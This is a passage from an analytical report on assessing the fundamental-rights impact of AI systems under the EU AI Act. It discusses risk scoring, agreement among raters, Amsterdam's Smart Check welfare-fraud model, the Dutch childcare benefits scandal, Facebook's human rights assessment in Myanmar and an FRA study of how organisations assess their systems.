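Suppose the supplier of the city's tool has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending any one applicant's file to the wrong employer. At least one such mistake among the 10,000 applicants is then almost certain, as with the housing office's wrongful refusals. On a scale where level 1 means below 1 per cent and level 4 means above 50 per cent, the city could truthfully enter a 1 for the chance that a given applicant is affected or a 4 for the chance that at least one is. If it rates the severity at 3 and multiplies the two ratings, the harm scores either 3 or 12 out of a possible 16.

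Using the expected number of people affected, ten, avoids the ambiguity. Mantelero's model also partly avoids it, because the assessor rates exposure separately from probability. The choice of event matters even more in an example from Gasiola and colleagues. One social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so a company that estimates the risk post by post will find very little risk, even though the effects of thousands of posts add up.

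People also choose different events without meaning to. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large company use an online tool to classify their own AI systems under the Act. On the questions about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use, and often put it in the wrong category as a result.

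The same data can support several estimates, even when everyone agrees on the event. Suppose the city runs a trial with 500 applications and no file goes missing.

| Method | Estimated chance per applicant | Expected cases among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate that treats every chance as equally plausible before the trial | about 0.2% | about 20 |
| Upper end of a 95 per cent confidence bound | about 0.6% | about 60 |

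Gasiola and colleagues trace such differences to "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and not from chance. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The city could then report that it found no cases in 500 trial applications and that there could be up to about 60 a year in use. A trial with 10,000 applications and no errors would lower the upper figure to about three, so having to report that figure would give the city a reason to collect more data.

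### Three rules for combining probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues compare three rules for doing so, and the choice of rule can change which harm the city looks at. The severities below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100 that assumes for the moment that severity has a unit.

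| Harm to an applicant | Severity | Probability | Severity × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health details become public | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| No recruiter reads a qualified applicant's CV | 40 | 10% | 4.0 |
| The reply comes a week late | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

Ranking by expected risk puts the late replies first and the publication of health details last by a wide margin. Under a severity-first rule with a threshold of 30, the city sets aside the late replies and investigates the probability of the other two harms. Under a probability-first rule with a threshold of 5 per cent, it sets aside the publication of health details without considering its severity. The order of the steps matters because the city does not assess a harm any further once it fails the first step.

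Gasiola and colleagues' evidence for their severity-first reading of the Act includes the ban on live facial recognition, which does not depend on how probable harm is, and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which contains only uses with severe potential effects. Probability is considered afterwards, when a provider argues under Article 6(3) that its listed system poses no significant risk. Some bans do mention probability, such as the one on exploiting a person's vulnerabilities in a way that is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, but they treat this as a second step. They also argue that when a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose.

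This is a plausible account of how lawmakers sorted AI systems into categories, but a ban that applies only if harm is reasonably likely could just as well mean that severity and probability count together. The account is also less useful for a FRIA, because a system that needs one is already in the high-risk category. The city still has to decide which of the tool's harms to deal with first. The better argument for starting with the most severe is the one behind the UN Guiding Principles, that an applicant cannot spread a grave loss over many cases as a company can.

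Gasiola and colleagues still rely on multiplication, however, because they want regulators to weigh a system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose, and the reduction in that risk against the costs of regulation. They conclude that assessors can rank severity without a monetary unit, but calculating expected risk also requires knowing how far apart severities are. They point out that economists, too, start from rankings of preferences. But economists can infer distances between outcomes only from more informative choices, such as whether to accept a guaranteed one-month delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing a benefit. Court judgments rarely contain choices of that kind.

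### Risk hacking

Each choice so far is defensible by itself, which leaves room for risk hacking, or choosing whichever definition gives the lowest risk. For the misdirected files, a city that counted the chance per applicant, estimated it from past frequency and multiplied it by severity would report a risk of zero, and an inspector would find no false statement in its assessment. Another city that counted the chance of at least one case a year and considered severity first would put the same harm near the top of its list.

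Providers have the strongest motive to rate risk low. If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, Article 6(3) can take the system out of the high-risk category, and the deployer then doesn't have to do a FRIA. A deployer that writes one has less to gain, since a bad result doesn't bar it from using the system, but a low rating still spares it the cost of safeguards and awkward questions from the press. Gasiola and colleagues add that regulators may instead want to classify a system as high-risk so that they can examine it more closely.

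Reviewers often cannot tell risk hacking from an honest choice by looking at a single assessment. Risk hacking would be easier to detect if every deployer had to use the same event, such as the number of people affected in a year, and state the data behind the estimate. The Commission could still add these requirements to the final template.

### Do assessors agree?

A simple test would be to give several teams the same file on an AI system and compare their ratings for each right. Nobody appears to have published such a study, but engineers have done the equivalent for chemical plants. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven teams analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage facility so that the coordinators could compare the results.

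The closest evidence on AI comes from people sorting systems into the Act's risk categories. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, 2024) asked 16 people who worked on AI, seven of them with a legal background, to classify eight systems under the draft Act. Each person classified four systems using only the relevant articles and four using a decision tree of 20 questions. Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance. By convention, 0.8 is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

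For four systems mentioned in the draft, alpha rose from 0.32 without the tree to 0.44 with it. For four harder cases, it fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Each case had only about eight ratings in each condition, so the changes may be noise, but every value is far below the threshold. Part of the problem may be that the tree's first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights, which is what people disagreed about. One participant asked, "When does it become significant harm?" For a system that recognises patients' emotions, about half the participants saw no significant breach of rights and half saw a possible one. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited.

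A newer study found more agreement on an easy case. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five classified a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk, which is fairly clear from the Act's list. The other system analyses medical scans and can also predict facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

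These studies measure agreement about legal categories, for which the Act supplies criteria. Raters have less text to rely on when deciding whether an interference with privacy is "medium" or "high", so they may well agree less. Even strong agreement would not prove much if the raters had similar backgrounds. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories and reached 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. The paper cautions that agreement among raters with the same professional profile shows consistency, not that their interpretation is right. For example, four lawyers could all rate a benefits system's impact as low because none of them has ever waited for a benefit payment.

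The best evidence about scores that combine graded judgements comes from computer security, where analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws. An analyst picks a level on eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs special access, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users and found that they answered several of the questions inconsistently, even for very common flaws. Nine months later, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

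That figure is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. If each person rated four flaws and had a one-in-four chance of changing each rating, 68 per cent (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>) would change at least one. Still, people who change one rating in four will disagree with one another at least as often. Inconsistency had more to do with unclear questions than with the analysts' experience. If that holds for rights, clearer definitions would help more than additional training.

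*A Personal Data Value at Risk (Pd-VaR) approach* (Enríquez, 2024) criticises DPIAs as superficial checklists with poorly informed scores and proposes a different remedy. Assessors would study the fines that data protection authorities have imposed, and use structured methods to make experts' estimates more consistent, such as collecting them anonymously. Anonymous estimates are easy to adopt and would stop a senior colleague's opinion from setting everyone else's. The fines are a poor guide to severity because they measure what an infringement costs the organisation. They depend partly on its turnover, and the British authority reduced some of them because of the COVID pandemic, although the pandemic did not reduce the harm the infringements caused.

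### What ratings can still do

The defence of ratings starts with comparisons that require the levels to be in the right order but don't depend on how far apart they are. If one recruitment product has a lower impact rating than its rival for every right, the city can prefer it without any arithmetic. If a harm is rated "very high" for severity, the city can investigate it before the others, which is all that a severity-first rule requires.

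Written reasons are the other part of the defence. An applicant can dispute "medium, because few CVs mention an illness" by pointing out that career breaks often reveal one, whereas a score of 48 gives her nothing specific to dispute. Participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues valued being able to justify their answers in free text, especially when they were unsure, even though the text did not affect the result. Mantelero thinks a FRIA should also show how reliable and current its evidence is, what expertise went into it and how far the experts agreed. If the city's assessors rated the tool separately before discussing it, they could record their disagreement with almost no extra effort, and an inspector would learn more from a split between "low" and "high" than from the "medium" they settled on.

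Cox still supported using matrices, with caution and an explanation of the judgements built into them. CVSS users seem to take a similar view, since 85 per cent of those surveyed considered the system inconsistent and 80 per cent found it useful. Their answers are evidence about its convenience, but not about whether companies repair the right flaws first.

The case for ratings is weakest when an authority compares assessments by different deployers, because one city may rate an impact "high" that another would rate "medium". Published examples with agreed ratings and reasons could reduce these differences. The organisation that maintains CVSS publishes 29 such examples, along with a specification and a user guide, but 30 per cent of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed had never read the documentation.

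## Which parts of an AI system's impact can be counted?

Once an organisation has tested an AI system or used it for a while, many of the system's effects leave records that can be counted. In the trial of the city's recruitment tool, 16 per cent of the women's CVs reached a recruiter, compared with 26 per cent of the men's. Two assessors may disagree about whether the tool has a "high" impact on non-discrimination, but they are unlikely to disagree for long about these figures, because either of them can open the files and count again.

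The housing office, for example, can count the people its system has judged, the refusals it later reversed, the complaints it upheld, and the days each applicant waited for a correction. The reversals give only a minimum count of wrongful refusals, because some people never challenge theirs. Suppose the office refused 2,000 people last year and reversed 12 refusals after complaints. Staff then re-examine a random sample of 400 refusals and find 20 mistakes. That is 5 per cent, give or take about two points, so the office probably refused between 60 and 140 people wrongly. The office would have to check more files to learn whether the mistakes fall more often on one group, because 20 mistakes are too few to tell.

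### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

Amsterdam counted errors by group for a model called Smart Check. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker reads the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find real problems more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay anything they were not entitled to.

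The newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's welfare fraud model with MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results and notes that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, although the differences did not change the findings.

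Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. To test for bias, they compared the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results for the first model.

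| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last, because the model was more often wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

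The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the first model would have shifted needless investigations onto men and migrants.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

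Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still contains this claim.

### The Participation Council's objections

*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review) describes three meetings with Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member panel of benefit recipients and advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were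 fraudulent.

Members also feared that the system would discriminate, and tests could confirm or ease that fear. Tests could not settle the objection about proportionality, because someone has to judge whether the 3 per cent, which is a count, justifies scoring everyone who asks for help. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group.

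Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. Equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Every further split leaves fewer people in each group, so a test is least able to detect bias in small groups.

### The pilot, and why the city stopped

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected Smart Check model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a difference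 the city had not checked for.

Lighthouse Reports has a likely explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The cut-off suited the training cases but was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

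Some of the gap may have been chance. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants and was wrong about 80 of them. If equal numbers of men and women applied, wrongly flagging 44 women and 36 men would produce a gap of 22 per cent. A difference of eight people could easily arise by chance.

The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but de Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

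The decision was reasonable even if the measured bias was partly noise, because the city wanted to use the model to help decide whom to investigate and had to show that it was fair. The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. By 2025 it had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

### Why equal error rates and equal selection rates conflict

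The measures in Amsterdam's table cannot all be equal across groups, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the housing office screens 1,000 applications from each of two groups. There are real errors in 100 applications from group A and 200 from group B, perhaps because group B's members have irregular incomes that are harder to report.

| | Group A | Group B with the same error rates | Group B with the same selection rate |
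|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with a real error that the system flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Correct applications that the system flags | 90 of 900 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 800 (6%) |
| All applications that the system flags | 170 (17%) | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |

If the system is equally accurate for both groups, it selects 24 per cent of group B and 17 per cent of group A. The office could raise the cut-off for group B until the system selects 17 per cent of each group, but an honest applicant in group A would then be more likely to face investigation than one in group B.

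In general, if *p* is the share of a group's applications with a real error, *h* the share of those that the system flags, and *f* the share of correct applications that it flags:

Selection rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

When *h* and *f* are the same for both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (h − f) × (p<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>), which is 0.7 × 0.1, or seven percentage points, in the example. The difference disappears only if both groups make errors equally often or if the system is no better than chance.

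Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this when it writes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A correction that flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed the gaps in the first three rows of Amsterdam's table while widening the one in the last row. The arithmetic only rules out closing all the gaps at once.

### Why a gap is not a finding of discrimination

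In a dispute, a judge chooses which measure matters. EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A fairness metric is evidence of the disadvantage, but it doesn't establish whether the practice is necessary or whether the law protects the group. For instance, the EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so Amsterdam's comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would matter under it only as a sign of different treatment by ethnic origin.

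In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that in discrimination cases EU judges deliberately use the context of each case to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap has to be, and what counts as a disadvantage. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a British condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The EU's court said this gap did not appear large enough, but that a smaller one might be if it persisted for years.

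Sometimes the disadvantage is hard to count. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, supposedly to prevent tampering. Residents could hardly read their meters, but the judges also considered the practice offensive and stigmatising, which a comparison of billing errors would not have shown.

One objection is that a fixed rule would be more useful. American regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The city's recruitment tool would fail this test, because women's selection rate of 16 per cent is only 62 per cent of men's 26 per cent, and an applicant could work that out without a lawyer. Under EU law, a developer cannot know in advance which gap a court would accept. This is a real drawback, and Wachter and her co-authors partly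 accept the objection, since they propose a standard statistic that developers would report and courts could use as a starting point. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, within comparable categories. Women wrote 63 per cent of the CVs that the city's tool rejected and 48 per cent of those it passed on.

The difficulty then lies in choosing the categories. If the city compared only people with equally long career breaks, the gap between women and men might disappear, because the tool marks down career breaks. The court would have to decide whether that comparison is fair. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, the algorithmic fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. Weerts recommends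 addressing its causes instead of optimising a model afterwards.

Metrics still matter in court. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. A gap in error rates can be such a fact, and an organisation that never measured its errors would struggle to rebut it.

### Does the number track the thing it is named after?

Psychologists who design tests ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, an accurate bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health.

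Smart Check's error rates depended on the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. A "false positive" was a case that the model flagged and an investigator considered unfounded, so if both were biased in the same way, the resulting mistakes would not have been counted as errors. The city's measure also counted all needless investigations equally, whether officials asked for a bank statement or turned up at someone's door.

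The city could have tested the label by having two investigators judge the same files separately, without seeing the model's score. If they often disagreed, that would have shown that the label depended on who applied it. The city could also have checked whether the cases they called worthy led to decisions that survived an appeal.

Other counts have the same problem. The number of complaints upheld, for instance, also rises when the office explains better how to complain.

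### What officials counted after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, sometimes a whole year's worth because of a missing signature. In 2013 it adopted a risk model, partly self-learning, to find applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model did not cause all the harm, because the wrongful practices began around 2004 and the repayment rules caused much of it.

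By the end of 2025, Dutch officials had assessed all of more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to a government update to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that it had paid more than €1.7 billion in total, an average of about €40,400 for each recognised victim. But about 60 per cent of recognised victims received exactly €30,000, the minimum. Parents could qualify for it with a wrongful claim of as little as €1,500, so the payments are a poor measure of how much each family lost.

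Even the number of victims is in doubt. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a reliable figure without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the average payment and the total are right, the state recognised about 42,000 parents, so the disputed cases could make up nearly half of them.

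The time to correction is easier to establish, and it is long. In September 2026 the foundation that handles most claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

One dispute concerns the children whom the authorities took from affected families, at least 1,675 between 2015 and 2021. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics office CBS, compared just under 5,000 victims with similar families that had also received childcare benefits. Victims had faced child protection measures more often even before the tax authority wronged them, which the study attributes to characteristics such as low income and single parenthood. It found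 no evidence that the scandal made such measures more common.

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, an independent committee chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, interviewed families and reached a very different conclusion. Its report *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) concludes that in almost all of these families, the scandal had damaged family life so badly that a child was eventually removed. Many of the families had lived quietly before the scandal.

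Both findings can be true. The statisticians looked for an average effect among all victims, and a rise confined to a few families could be too small to detect. They did not know whether a family had to repay €1,500 or €50,000, and they could not study removals separately from other measures. They also warned that their result did not rule out harm in individual cases. The committee could follow how debt led to stress, conflict and finally removal in one home, but without a comparison group it could not estimate how many children the authorities would have removed anyway.

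A court can rule on harm to one family without knowing the average. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, three members of parliament, refers to a judgment published in November 2026 in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Reviewing each file would be the best way to find out about harm to the other families. The government had promised to do this but is not doing it for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

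### From tests of a model to claims about rights

Benefits decisions leave records, but a chatbot or a headline generator may affect rights without deciding anything about anyone. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a way to assess such systems. Evaluators choose a specific use and the tasks in it that could harm rights. They then design metrics for the scale, scope and likelihood of the harm, and interpret the results for each right. They don't measure whether the harm can be undone, because that depends on the organisation using the model.

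As a test, they asked five language models to write headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. To measure the impact on the right of access to information, they counted how often the headlines corrected the claim. Overall, 53.3 per cent corrected it explicitly, 28.2 per cent implicitly and 18.5 per cent not at all. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest failure rate, at 13.8 per cent, and LLaMA 4 Maverick the highest, at 24.8 per cent. But when Claude failed to correct the claim, it referred to ethnicity more often than any other model. The counts alone do not determine whether fewer failures make up for failures that point more directly at the targeted group.

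Freedom of thought was harder to measure. The researchers placed each headline on a left-right scale and compared it with the newspaper's original. The models strengthened the original slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent.

The last step again depends on judgement. Raman and colleagues rate the likelihood of harm to access to information as medium, citing the share of headlines that left the claim uncorrected. They rate it as high for freedom of thought, although changes of slant were much rarer. They may have given more weight to the finding that every model's output mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. The framework has no rule for turning percentages into levels, so another team could choose "low" from the same figures.

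The researchers accept much of this. They write that metrics alone are not claims about human rights risk, decline to combine them into a single score, and warn against favoring what is easy to measure. A more basic problem is construct validity. No readers took part in the test, so the numbers measure the slant of the headlines, not their effect on anyone's thinking. An experiment could survey people before and after they read the headlines, but it would measure persuasion, and an ordinary newspaper editorial persuades people without interfering with their freedom of thought.

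### Rights that leave few records

Access to benefits is among the easiest rights to measure, because the law defines who is entitled to what. An official can compare a refusal with the rules, then count the months without payment and the euros withheld. Many aspects of non-discrimination can also be counted, provided that the organisation knows which groups its applicants belong to and a lawyer considers whether gaps between those groups are justified.

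Harm to dignity, the first right in the Charter, leaves fewer useful records. Amsterdam could count unannounced home visits, and the Dutch tax authority could count the parents it had labelled as fraudsters. Those counts show how many people the authorities treated this way, but they are little help in judging how humiliating the treatment was, which may depend on an official's tone or whether the neighbours were watching.

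Some effects become known only when someone asks the people affected. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen learned that parents had often been too ashamed to explain their debts, and that some children had concluded the trouble at home was their own fault. One young person wanted to shed the label of an unmanageable child. An interviewer could ask a thousand such children the same question and count the answers, but only after learning from one of them what to ask.

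## What happens when organisations assess their own AI systems?

Under the AI Act, the organisation that uses a system decides whether anyone counts the system's errors or talks to the people it affects. Some organisations assessed their own systems before any law required it, and those assessments show how they go about it. The assessment that Facebook commissioned of its own effects in Myanmar is one of the most criticised.

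### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's army killed and raped people and burned villages in a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 650,000 people fled the country. UN investigators recommended prosecuting the military for genocide and described how officials and Buddhist monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021, *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*). About 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, nearly everyone with internet access.

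Facebook hired the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar, and BSR did the work from May to September 2018. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), its staff consulted around 60 people on two visits. They joined meetings that Facebook managed on one visit and worked independently on the other. Facebook had no staff, offices or data in the country for them to inspect. Facebook paid for the assessment and commented on a draft, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR stressed that the assessment was not an audit and did not judge how well Facebook's policies worked in practice.

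BSR ranked the impacts by severity, likelihood, how closely Facebook was connected to them, and how much influence Facebook had over them. It put security at the top of the list because people had used the platform to incite violence. Its recommendations included a company human rights policy, a team that understood Myanmar, and better AI for detecting posts that broke the rules.

Facebook published BSR's assessment of its human rights impact in Myanmar in November 2018. Alex Warofka, a policy manager at Facebook, conceded that until that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence (Warofka 2018, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*). News outlets reported this as an admission of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, argues that the assessment's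 findings were different. Latonero and Agarwal report that BSR concluded Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to the harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that cause or contribute to harm should help to remedy it, so this conclusion mattered more to the Rohingya than Warofka's admission.

### What the assessors left out

Latonero and Agarwal object that the assessment does not examine News Feed, the algorithm that chooses which posts each user sees. It favours posts likely to attract reactions, so it can spread sensational falsehoods. They also object that BSR did not connect the state's decades of discrimination against the Rohingya to Facebook's decision to operate there. In their view, this shifted responsibility from the product to the people using it.

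BSR's report largely supports the objection about News Feed. Its description of Facebook's products mentions that an algorithm ranks posts, but the AI recommendations in its summary concern enforcing the content rules. One recommendation, to research how hate speech is distributed, comes close to the question that Latonero and Agarwal wanted answered. BSR chose not to repeat the history that the UN and human rights groups had already published. This saved space, but it also made it easy to discuss discrimination on Facebook without discussing the group that had suffered most.

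The assessment's scope may explain both omissions. BSR was assessing Facebook in Myanmar and said it was not assessing the company worldwide. A country is a sensible boundary for assessing a mine, but the algorithm was not specific to Myanmar and its designers did not work there.

BSR started the assessment in May 2018 and the UN investigators reported in August, so Latonero and Agarwal are wrong that Facebook commissioned it after the UN had found genocide. Their complaint about timing still holds, because the expulsions were over by then. Activists from Myanmar had warned the company repeatedly between 2015 and 2017, and some had travelled to its headquarters in California. An assessment before Facebook expanded in Myanmar could have found the discrimination in existing human rights reports.

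Latonero and Agarwal accept that causation would be extremely hard to establish, but point out that an assessor can find that a company contributed to a harm without it. An assessment of News Feed therefore didn't have to prove that it caused particular killings. Facebook could have measured something narrower, such as how many more people saw posts attacking the Rohingya in the ranked feed than would have seen them in date order. Only Facebook had the data for that comparison. Instead, Facebook (2018) reported that the company had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in three months. That figure measures how much its moderators and software removed, but not how much hate speech remained or how many people had already read it.

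### What providers and deployers told the EU's rights agency

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), suggests that many organisations do nothing comparable to the assessment Facebook commissioned. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, with 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

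| Field | Interviews | One of the systems discussed | The right most obviously at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Analysing speech to establish where an applicant comes from | Two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum |
| Education | 6 | Assessing young children's reading | Nobody mentioned the right to education |
| Employment | 7 | Ranking job applicants | Nobody mentioned the right to engage in work |
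| Law enforcement | 6 | Estimating whether a complaint to the police is false | Nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Classifying the health of people who apply for social insurance | Nobody mentioned the right to social assistance |

Most interviewees thought first of privacy, data protection and discrimination, but they could still address a harm without naming the right involved. One school deployer realised the reading tool might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and had the provider adjust the texts. Another sent parents a letter calling the tool's analyses "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results.

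Organisations mostly judged risk by discussing it. A deployer in the asylum field called it an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise applicants' rights. A provider of a speech-analysis tool said there was no risk to the right to asylum, then conceded that the tool's evidence might influence the asylum decision. One employer tested for gender and age bias, which raised awareness but did not change any process or policy.

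Even a formal check can miss problems. One AI system used in prisons estimates, among other things, whether prisoners will reoffend or become violent. Its deployer cited two audits that had found no bias in the variables it used, but an outside expert told FRA that the system seemed to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. Both could be right, because an audit limited to the system's variables can miss bias against a group that those variables do not record.

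Many organisations relied on human oversight to prevent harm, but FRA found little evidence that they had tested whether it or their other safeguards worked. LoanLens's low scores came from the same assumption that human oversight would prevent harm.

The sample is small, FRA does not claim it is representative, and the interviews took place before anyone had to carry out a FRIA. But recruiting people was hard, and those who agreed to talk were probably more comfortable with the subject than those who refused, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

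### What a DPIA leaves unexamined

FRA found that assessments focus on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, much as it had found in 2020. The main change was that more people were aware of discrimination. These findings are the best available indication of how narrowly organisations apply the DPIA, but they are indirect, because FRA interviewed people about their assessments and did not analyse completed DPIAs.

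The police tool in the table shows the danger of relying on data protection law to trigger an assessment. According to one expert, the police did not assess the tool because they thought it did not process personal data. Another expert disagreed. Unless someone recognises that a system needs a DPIA, its effect on the presumption of innocence also goes unexamined.

Copying parts of a DPIA into a FRIA will not fill these gaps. FRA recommends that every assessment cover at least privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and the right to an effective remedy. It also recommends adding the rights specific to the field, so the housing office would add the right to social assistance, even if its DPIA was thorough.

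### What Dutch officials found unworkable

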